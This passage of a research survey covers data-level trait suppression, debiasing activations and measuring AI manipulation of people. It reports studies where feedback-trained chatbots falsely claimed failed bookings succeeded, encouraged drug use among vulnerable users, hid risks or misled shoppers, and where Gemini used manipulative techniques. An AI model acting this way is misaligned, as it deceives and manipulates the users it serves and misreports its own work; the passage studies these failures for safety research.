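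A developer could also divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which means accepting only differences of at least about 5.3 standard errors. The refusal example would still pass, but the developer would miss weaker patterns. In a group of 400 pairs with the same standard deviation, the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time rises from about 0.06 to 0.12.

Ranking results by the size of the difference favors small groups, where chance differences are larger. The smallest group had 28 pairs and the median group had 401, so chance differences would typically be almost four times as large in the smallest group as in the median one. A real difference may also be harmless. One cluster in the viewer covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity, and a statistic can't determine whether a preference for or against such material is a fault.

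Comparing each group with the rest of the data can also miss a pattern that is equally strong in every group. Bhalla and colleagues chose this comparison because preferred responses may activate more features just because they are longer, and subtracting the overall average removes that effect. But if the preferred responses were more overconfident by the same amount in every group, the subtraction would remove that difference too. To catch it, a developer would also have to look at the overall averages.

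The test can find only what the features represent. The autoencoder captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations on Dolci, and a trait could lie in the remaining 17%. Subliminal traits may be even harder to find, because pairs selected by a hidden system prompt can contain no text related to the trait.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, study how a model changes during training instead of using a fixed list of features. A language model compares responses from successive saved versions and suggests, in words, what the reward seems to favor. The method repeatedly adds the suggestion that best explains the part of the reward not yet explained. It captured over 90% of the behavior of several reward models, but developers can use it only after the training run.

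### Four ways to keep a concept out of training

Once someone has chosen a concept to suppress, Bhalla and colleagues offer four ways to do it. The most direct is to subtract a concept score from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ measures how strongly the response expresses concept $u$, for example according to a probe or an autoencoder feature. If a response earns 2 points, its overconfidence score is 1.5 and $\lambda = 1$, its adjusted total is 0.5 points. A negative $\lambda$ amplifies the concept instead.

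Another way to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait is to give it a prompt during training that asks for that trait. If the prompt already makes overconfident answers likely, less change to the weights is needed to produce them. The developer removes the prompt after training. Activation steering works similarly, but shifts the model's activations toward the trait instead of using a prompt.

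In DPO, both methods reduce how strongly a pair changes the model. At the start of training, an ordinary pair has a weight of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the prompt or steering already accounts for one point of the preference, the weight falls to $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27.

The remaining way is to filter the data, by removing whole examples or only the tokens that express the concept.

### Altering 5% of the data

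To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted five unwanted traits in Dolci: overconfidence, cheerfulness, formality, avoiding conflict, and mentioning goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts so that each showed a trait. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they generated new pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

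This small share was enough to instill every trait. In the goblin experiment, half of the responses to one set of test prompts mentioned goblins. All four methods reduced the traits substantially, but filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence. The researchers filtered individual tokens, which works for goblins because the trait consists of particular words. Overconfidence is spread across a whole response, in its tone and the doubts it leaves out, so deleting a few tokens doesn't remove it. Filtering whole examples would have made the test trivial, since removing the altered examples would leave an ordinary training run.

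The researchers in this test knew which traits they had planted and had separate examples of each, so the test shows that a developer can suppress a known trait but not whether they could find an unknown one. The traits were also visible in the text, unlike those in subliminal learning.

Faults already in Dolci were harder to remove. For four narrow behaviors, including the flattery about physics, the best method reduced the behavior on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. The methods treat concepts as independent, and flattery about physics is hard to separate from flattery in general. Suppressing bold text also reduced other formatting, such as emojis and tables. Subtracting a score worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests. It was the only method that did this fairly consistently without making the model refuse more harmless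 requests.

### Removing demographic directions

A developer can't always trace a bias to particular data, especially in a model that someone else trained. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead edited the activations of finished models while the models screened job applicants.

Researchers gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's race or gender and instructed them not to discriminate. In a simple test, four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. When the researchers added details about a real employer, such as Meta's description of its culture, the gaps grew to as much as 11 points. Wherever bias appeared, it favored Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

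To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference. After rescaling, this gives a direction $d$ of length 1. They then changed each list of activations $h$ to

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d - m)\,d$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along $d$. If the averages are 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, and every reading becomes 1 whatever it was before. They did the same for gender, at every token and in every layer.

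The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. It also worked when the résumés signaled race through membership in a college alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The method requires the developer to know which attribute to neutralize, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only for race (Black and White applicants) and gender (men and women). The edit also applies to every request, so it could do harm where a demographic attribute should affect the answer, as with some medical questions. A hiring tool could leave it on all the time, but a general chatbot would need a way to decide when to use it.

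## Measuring manipulation by its effects on people

Audits, probes and data filters examine a model or its training data. Manipulation also involves the person talking to the model, so researchers have to study people to measure it. They first have to decide what counts as manipulation, and philosophers haven't agreed on a definition.

### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which takes away options, are different because both are open. To apply this definition, an observer has to know what the person noticed, and asking them is unreliable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll,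 Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may misunderstand what an AI system is doing, and that asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

Some manipulation isn't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parents know exactly what the teenager is doing and may still give in. Experiments can measure separately whether people notice manipulation and whether they give in to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) records how many manipulative messages participants flag and how often they choose the option the chatbot is steering them toward.

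Concealment may make manipulation more effective, even if manipulation can also be open. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most dangerous and effective kinds of manipulation as those that shape people's judgment without their fully realizing how or why.

Another definition is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages but not guilt trips, since a person being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do. If it means any non-rational influence, it covers too much, including graphic pictures of smoke-damaged lungs and dressing up for a job interview. Either way, the observer would need to know how the person reached the decision. A related view defines manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. The observer must then know which beliefs are false and which emotions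 fit.

Many definitions also require intent, which is hard to apply to software. An algorithm that tests many versions of a shopping site and keeps whichever sells the most may settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. To check this, researchers would need to know what the system predicts and what it is pursuing, and both are hard to determine in language models. Researchers can more easily show that training gives a model an incentive to influence people, but the model may never act on that incentive.

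Harm isn't a reliable sign of manipulation either. A friend might manipulate someone into not going back to an abusive partner, and the person might be much better off. Harm also depends on a comparison, because an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. A 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), relied on the same comparison. It would have banned certain manipulative techniques if they led to significant harm through a decision that the person "would not have otherwise taken".

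### The missing comparison

In the example of the gym membership, let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if user $i$ keeps paying after the chatbot's friendly reply and 0 if not, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for a neutral reply. The effect of the friendly reply on that user is

$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

but each user gets only one of the replies, so we never see both terms. Comparing the user before and after the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because people change their minds for other reasons.

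Random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from the reply, so the difference between their averages estimates the average of the individual effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{friendly}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{neutral}]$$

The average effect is 15 percentage points, since 60% of users keep the membership after the friendly reply and 45% after the neutral one. The friendly reply may have persuaded 15% of users to stay and had no effect on anyone else, or it may have persuaded 55% to stay and annoyed 40% into canceling. This kind of experiment cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, because both produce the same 15-point difference.

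*What's the Harm?* (2022) explains that even experimental data can't identify the share of people harmed by a change. Researchers can only calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with the data, though information about the participants can narrow the range. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot is harmless, because the chatbot may have helped some people and hurt others.

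Even so, experiments can answer questions that definitions can't. Klenk and Hancock (2019), replying to Susser and colleagues, argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology really reduces people's autonomy.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) reports the largest test of a language model described here. The team ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

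Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the British police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a gentler, slower one.

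The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- The control group read six static information cards, which together favored one side.
- A second group chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- A third group chatted with a version of Gemini that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

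The chats lasted at least five exchanges, and participants then gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the person started on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if the person started neutral or on the same side, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, if someone started at 40 and talked to a chatbot that opposed the policy, their belief counted as strengthened if they ended at 20 or below.

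Participants also had chances to act on their views. They could sign a petition, ask to speak to a financial or health adviser, or give up part of a small bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement. The study's published counts give the following percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Chat with hidden goal | Chat with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
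| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
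| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after the chat with manipulative instructions and 328 didn't, so the odds were 0.96. After the cards, 99 did and 489 didn't, so the odds were 0.20. The ratio of these odds is about 4.8, the largest in the study. People were only about three times as likely to strengthen their belief after the chat as after the cards (49% versus 17%), so the odds ratio shouldn't be read as a ratio of probabilities.

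On policy and finance, both chats changed significantly more beliefs than the cards did. They also led to more petition signatures and more investment of the bonus, but the increases in donations and requests for a financial adviser weren't significant. On health, the chat with manipulative instructions flipped significantly more beliefs than the cards did, but neither chat had any other significant gain over the cards. The other chat strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. Neither chat significantly changed what people did about their health.

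Because the cards used for comparison were also one-sided, the experiments measured how much a chat adds to a written argument, not its effect compared with no influence. The cards' persuasiveness also varied by subject. The finance cards contained analysts' opinions and strengthened 17% of beliefs, while the health cards contained reviews from supposed users and strengthened 58%. The chat with manipulative instructions strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health than in finance, so the finding that the model was least effective on health partly reflects the more persuasive health cards, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

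Results differed between countries on every measure, mostly between India and the other two. On policy and health, for example, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act. However, these tests combined the chat groups with the card group, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the whole experiment, but they don't show that the chatbot's added effect differed.

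### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, which is whether people changed, from propensity, which is how often the model used manipulative techniques. They measured propensity because they regard manipulation as wrong even when it fails. If propensity also predicted efficacy, developers could count techniques in a model's responses instead of running an experiment on thousands of people.

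They looked for eight techniques:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- maligning another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- making false promises
- pressing people to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

Another language model checked each response in the policy chats for manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model had been told to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had been given only a hidden goal, with no instruction to use them.

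Propensity predicted efficacy poorly. The manipulative instructions made the techniques more than three times as common, but increased the share of strengthened policy beliefs only from 55% to 56% and the share of flipped ones from 46% to 49%. Neither difference was significant, though a modest effect is still possible because the 95% confidence interval for strengthened beliefs runs from about −4 to +6 points. The instructions significantly affected strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health, but the researchers didn't count techniques in those chats.

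People were more likely to change their beliefs in chats where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information, and less likely in chats where it appealed to fear or guilt. No individual technique was significantly associated with what people did afterward. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign techniques to chats. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective.

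Errors in counting the techniques could also hide a real relationship. The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. In a small sample of the difficult examples, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more often than expected by chance, and they agreed with laypeople no more often than chance.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer relationship. In its study of 120 people, more manipulative wording went with higher scores on an index of compliance, trust and emotional reaction. But the paper gives the correlation as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, so its result is weak evidence against the much larger DeepMind study.

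### Telling manipulation from persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments change beliefs too. They cite earlier experiments in which chatbots changed people's political views mainly by giving them facts. They also suggest that the chats may have had such a large effect in finance, the largest in the study, because a conversation helped participants understand the investment task, which would mean that part of the effect came from education.

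The difference between the two chats better measures what manipulation added, because participants talked with the same model in both. For flipped beliefs, this difference was about 3 points in policy and finance and 14 points in health. But the model with only a hidden goal also sometimes used manipulative techniques, and it never told participants that it was trying to persuade them. A cleaner experiment would add a chatbot that argued openly for the same conclusion, using only accurate evidence.

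Researchers can separate persuasion from manipulation by testing whether people's beliefs became more accurate. For example, they could ask users who kept their gym membership what it costs and how to cancel it. If the chatbot led them to give more wrong answers than a neutral reply did, it misled them, whatever they decided. Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief but not accuracy. They could have measured accuracy in the health experiments, where they had invented the facts, by asking questions such as what share of users feel groggy after taking the fast-acting sleeping tablet (30%).

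This test does not work for issues with no answer key, such as whether the police should use facial recognition. A chatbot can also mislead by stating only some of the true facts, so the test questions would have to cover whatever it left out. And a person's false belief does not prove manipulation, because the chatbot may have made a mistake.

Another test is whether people still approve once they know what happened. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated "feel played", which is not how people usually feel after hearing a good argument. Researchers could reveal the chatbot's goal and techniques, then ask participants whether they would have agreed to them and whether they want to keep their new view. But people may defend a choice because they have already made it. They may also be grateful for manipulation, for example if a friend manipulated them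 into staying away from an abusive partner. Others may resent a hidden goal even though the arguments were sound. Carroll and colleagues also warn that asking people about manipulation may suggest the answer.

The remaining option is to judge the means directly, as the DeepMind team did when it counted techniques. This can identify failed attempts, because it doesn't require any change in the person. But the same technique can be fair in one case and manipulative in another. For example, making someone feel guilty about planning something seriously wrong may not be manipulative. A list of techniques can also miss influence that comes from how a model presents the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that the patient would be less likely to agree if told it had a 10% fatality rate. Both statements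 are true, and the surgeon's choice between them wouldn't count as any of the eight techniques.

These approaches work better together. Researchers could write two versions of a reply with the same facts, add a technique such as false urgency to one, and show each person a version chosen at random. If the version with false urgency changed more decisions and left people with less accurate beliefs, that would be good evidence of manipulation. Asif and colleagues did part of this by comparing manipulative replies with neutral ones of similar meaning. The full experiment would still show only an average effect, and someone would have to decide that false urgency is an unfair way to influence people.

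### Ethical limits on experiments

The most convincing experiment would test whether a chatbot can lead people into decisions that seriously hurt them, but Akbulut and colleagues say that deliberately causing real harm to participants would be indefensible. So they invented the funds, supplements and charities, kept the bonuses to a few dollars, and debriefed participants afterward with a compulsory quiz. A review board within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work.

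These precautions limit what the results can show. People who give up part of a $3 bonus might be more careful when investing their savings, or more vulnerable to fear. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says that behavior in the experiments doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world. The company is still working out how to ethically study higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs. The experiments also didn't cover companionship or mental health, where a chatbot might influence someone over months.

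Measuring manipulation also makes informed consent difficult. Participants normally have a right to know what an experiment involves, but telling them that a chatbot is about to manipulate them could remove the effect the researchers want to measure. The DeepMind team therefore misled participants until the debriefing, for example by telling those in the finance experiments that they were testing an investment platform.

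Simulated participants avoid these problems because nobody can get hurt. Akbulut and colleagues had language models play the participants in some policy chats, which also let the researchers give Gemini more aggressive instructions. Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 64.5% of its responses when told to manipulate, 22.3% when given only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when asked to help with a decision. But these simulations could measure only propensity, because a new opinion reported by a language model playing a voter doesn't show that a real voter would have changed their mind.

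## Training on what happens after the conversation

Experiments on users can show how a chatbot affects people. A developer could also turn the results into a reward, so that replies that turn out well for the user score higher than replies that merely please them. One reason to try this is that models rewarded for immediate approval can learn to manipulate people.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

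In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model. They retrained the chatbot after each round of conversations. This work came five months before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who felt drawn to violence or drugs, because those users rewarded encouragement. These habits appeared within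 a few rounds, although the model had started with ordinary safety training.

Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran versions in which only some users did. They gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

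Safeguards did less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

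Collecting feedback later helps only if the harm is apparent by then. In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, acted on the answer, and then rated the chatbot. The simulation assumed that they enjoyed the experience, which the researchers concede is unrealistic, and the model learned to leave out the risks.

### How users rate conversations that may weaken their autonomy

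Anthropic has since looked for similar patterns in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using language models to classify the transcripts so that users' messages stayed private. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values.

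About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers classified another 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where a user had visibly adopted a false belief. They were far below average where users had acted against their own values, as when someone sent a message Claude had written and then told Claude "it wasn't me". These users often said they regretted it, while most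 of those with false beliefs still held them.

This fits the idea that immediate approval fails when people don't yet know something has gone wrong, but doesn't prove it. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who seek validation may simply give higher ratings in general.

Users appear to prefer disempowering replies, but a reward model doesn't necessarily favor them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used an Anthropic reward model to select the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so the reward model didn't filter them out either. The researchers recommend studying training methods that use long-term outcomes.

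### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which simulates what happens after the user acts and shows the evaluator the result before asking for a rating.

They distinguish two values of a conversation. In simplified form, these are

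$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{user}}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{sim}}}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has a certain feature, and $U(s)$ is how well the user's decision works out in that state. Foresight value averages $U(s)$ over the user's beliefs after the conversation, $b_{\text{user}}$, while hindsight value averages it over a simulator's predictions, $P_{\text{sim}}$.

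In the paper's example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the false claim leaves the shopper 95% sure that a television is suitable, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so the false claim scores higher on immediate feedback. In hindsight, the false claim scores −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

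The simulator is also a language model. If it read the claim about 8K resolution, it might treat the claim as true and predict a happy customer, and the chatbot would then get a higher reward for misleading the simulator. To prevent this, the simulator's prompt includes what the shopper bought but leaves out the conversation, so a reply can change the simulated outcome only by changing what the shopper does.

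The simulator may still make errors, but the chatbot can't make them worse by talking. The chatbot can still learn to give bad advice from those errors. If the simulator overrates a brand, for example, the chatbot will learn to recommend it. The evaluator also remembers the conversation when giving the rating, so the chatbot's charm may still raise its score.

### Testing hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users and simulated the outcomes. For each task, the researchers used 10,000 comparisons between conversations for training and 1,000 for validation, and they tested on 1,200 further scenarios.

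They measured success by a "true utility" that ignores the user's opinion:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the purchase fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable option}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it meets the requirement} \end{cases}$$

A shopper who pays 1,500 dollars for a suitable television when another suitable one costs 1,000 therefore gets 0.67. On the shopping task, Llama-2-7B had these averages, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

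| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from a small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, users were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The small simulator was Llama-2-7B, the same model that was being trained, which suggests that the simulator needn't be stronger than the model in training, at least when the outcome is as simple as a product feature.

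The effect carried over to other tasks. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 on a set of hallucination tests before training. After training only on shopping, it averaged 0.50 if trained with hindsight and 0.43 if trained with immediate feedback.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in a mock store with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot on a five-point scale after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement and chose whether to return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

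| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The second rating can also miss mistakes. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out.

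Predicting whether someone will be glad to have kept a gym membership is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution, because it depends on their health, habits and other plans. Models trained to imitate people are improving, but they can exploit shortcuts in that training. The 8-billion-parameter model in *OdysSim* (2026) performs at the level of leading general models on tests of human simulation. However, some judges took off points for each mistake, so the simulator could raise its score by giving short, generic replies that contained little to check. A simulated user who gives such replies would be a poor guide to what real users will regret.

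### Delay and noise in real outcomes

Training on real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but the outcomes arrive late. A developer that asks users about a decision three months afterward may have already replaced the model that advised them. Liang and colleagues prove that waiting longer brings the evaluator's judgment closer to the user's full utility if later consequences count for less. If each week counts 90% as much as the week before, the first 20 weeks carry about 88% of the total weight, which is reasonable for advice about buying a television but less so for advice about a pension.

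Advertisers have dealt with delayed outcomes for years. If a customer clicks on an ad on Monday and buys on Friday, data collected on Wednesday will wrongly label the click a failure. *DMRL* (2026) lists methods for correcting such premature labels. Another approach is to reward an early signal that predicts the later outcome. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight in training to viewing choices that past data link to long-term satisfaction, because the true long-term measures are "noisy and delayed". *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) applies a similar approach to users' return to a site, scoring a recommendation by what the user does next.

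A substitute measure learned from old data can stop predicting the outcome it stands in for once a model trains on it. For example, users who come back to discuss a decision may tend to make better decisions, but a chatbot rewarded for return visits could get them by leaving questions unanswered.

Noise is a bigger obstacle, because one conversation is a small part of anyone's life. Suppose one style of reply raises users' later satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations. To detect this with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, an experiment needs

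$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.842)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

conversations in each arm. If only one user in ten answers the follow-up questions, it needs 15,700. A developer who instead compared single outcomes, one from each style, would find the better style ahead only about 53% of the time, assuming the outcomes follow a bell curve. A reward model can learn from labels that noisy, but it takes a lot of them. GRPO has a further difficulty, since it compares several replies to the same prompt, and a real user gets one reply and lives through one outcome.

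The outcomes can also be biased. People a chatbot sends to a doctor will on average have worse health afterward than people it reassures, because they were already sicker. A model rewarded on raw outcomes would learn to reassure everyone. Assigning replies at random would remove this bias, but no one should randomly reassure people who may be seriously ill. The users who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who don't, for instance if people who regret taking a chatbot's advice stop using it.

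Even a reliable measure of the outcome doesn't show which replies caused it. If a user is better off after a conversation with 30 replies, ordinary reinforcement learning gives all 30 the same credit. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests training a second model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation, then rewarding each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 after the first reply and falls to 0.3 after the second, and the outcome turns out to be 0.4. The first reply earns 0.1 and the second −0.3, and a final correction of 0.1 brings the total to −0.1. This total is the outcome minus the starting prediction, so raising the prediction partway through doesn't increase it unless the outcome also improves. The method divides credit among the replies but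 doesn't establish that they caused the outcome, since the prediction may have risen because the user mentioned good news.

### Whose outcome counts

Sales and votes also happen after the conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Misleading or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

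The rates were mostly low and the changes uneven. With one training method, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive, but its sales barely rose. The persuasion did have some effect outside the simulation, where people shown pairs of product descriptions chose the trained Llama's version 56% of the time.

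In both this experiment and Liang and colleagues' study, a customer decides whether to buy. El and Zou rewarded the seller's result, while Liang and colleagues rewarded what the customer thought of the purchase afterward. A company that trains a shopping assistant on completed purchases is also using an outcome, but it is the seller's outcome, so the company has no reason to expect the honesty that Liang and colleagues' reward produced.

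### Outcomes that the model can shape

Hindsight simulation assumes that the user's knowledge improves while their preferences stay the same. But a chatbot can change what people want, so a user who says months later that everything turned out well may be saying so because of the chatbot's influence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman named Alice who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it soothes them, and Alice goes back to fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, and a follow-up survey would record a success, even though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

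Their second example has numbers. An assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand and at +100 once he believes. Suppose that leaving him alone counts as 0. Three days of conspiracy theories then score as follows:

| Whose judgment counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is when he sees each one | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
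| Bob as he ends up | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A rating given in hindsight uses the last row. People's judgments often improve with time and experience, which is the usual argument for rating this way. But a hindsight rating ignores every objection the person had before the influence worked, so it rewards influence more than the other two do.

Going by Bob's original judgment has different problems. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would have kept him one. It can also make a person miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life, and an assistant that follows his original wish will push him into it and keep him there.

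Changing how far ahead the model plans doesn't solve the problem. A longer horizon discourages clickbait, which brings an immediate gain and reduces trust later. However, it encourages the model to turn Bob into a believer, since that brings a loss at first but a gain from the third day.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One judges the assistant by the preferences a person would have developed without it, which loses the benefit of a tutor or therapist who helps someone become better than they would otherwise have been. The strictest allows only behavior that every version of the person would prefer to having no assistant. In Bob's case, the assistant would have to do nothing. Each objective either rewards some unwanted influence or is too restrictive to be useful. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without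 having solved this problem.

There is good evidence that preferences change this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had been unsure beforehand. A survey of people who took a chatbot's advice would therefore tend to understate their regret.

Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern how AI changes people's preferences rather than treat those preferences as a fixed target. They want changes that rest on accurate beliefs and that people endorse on reflection. Requiring endorsement on reflection does little to protect Bob, since he endorses the conspiracy theories once he believes them.

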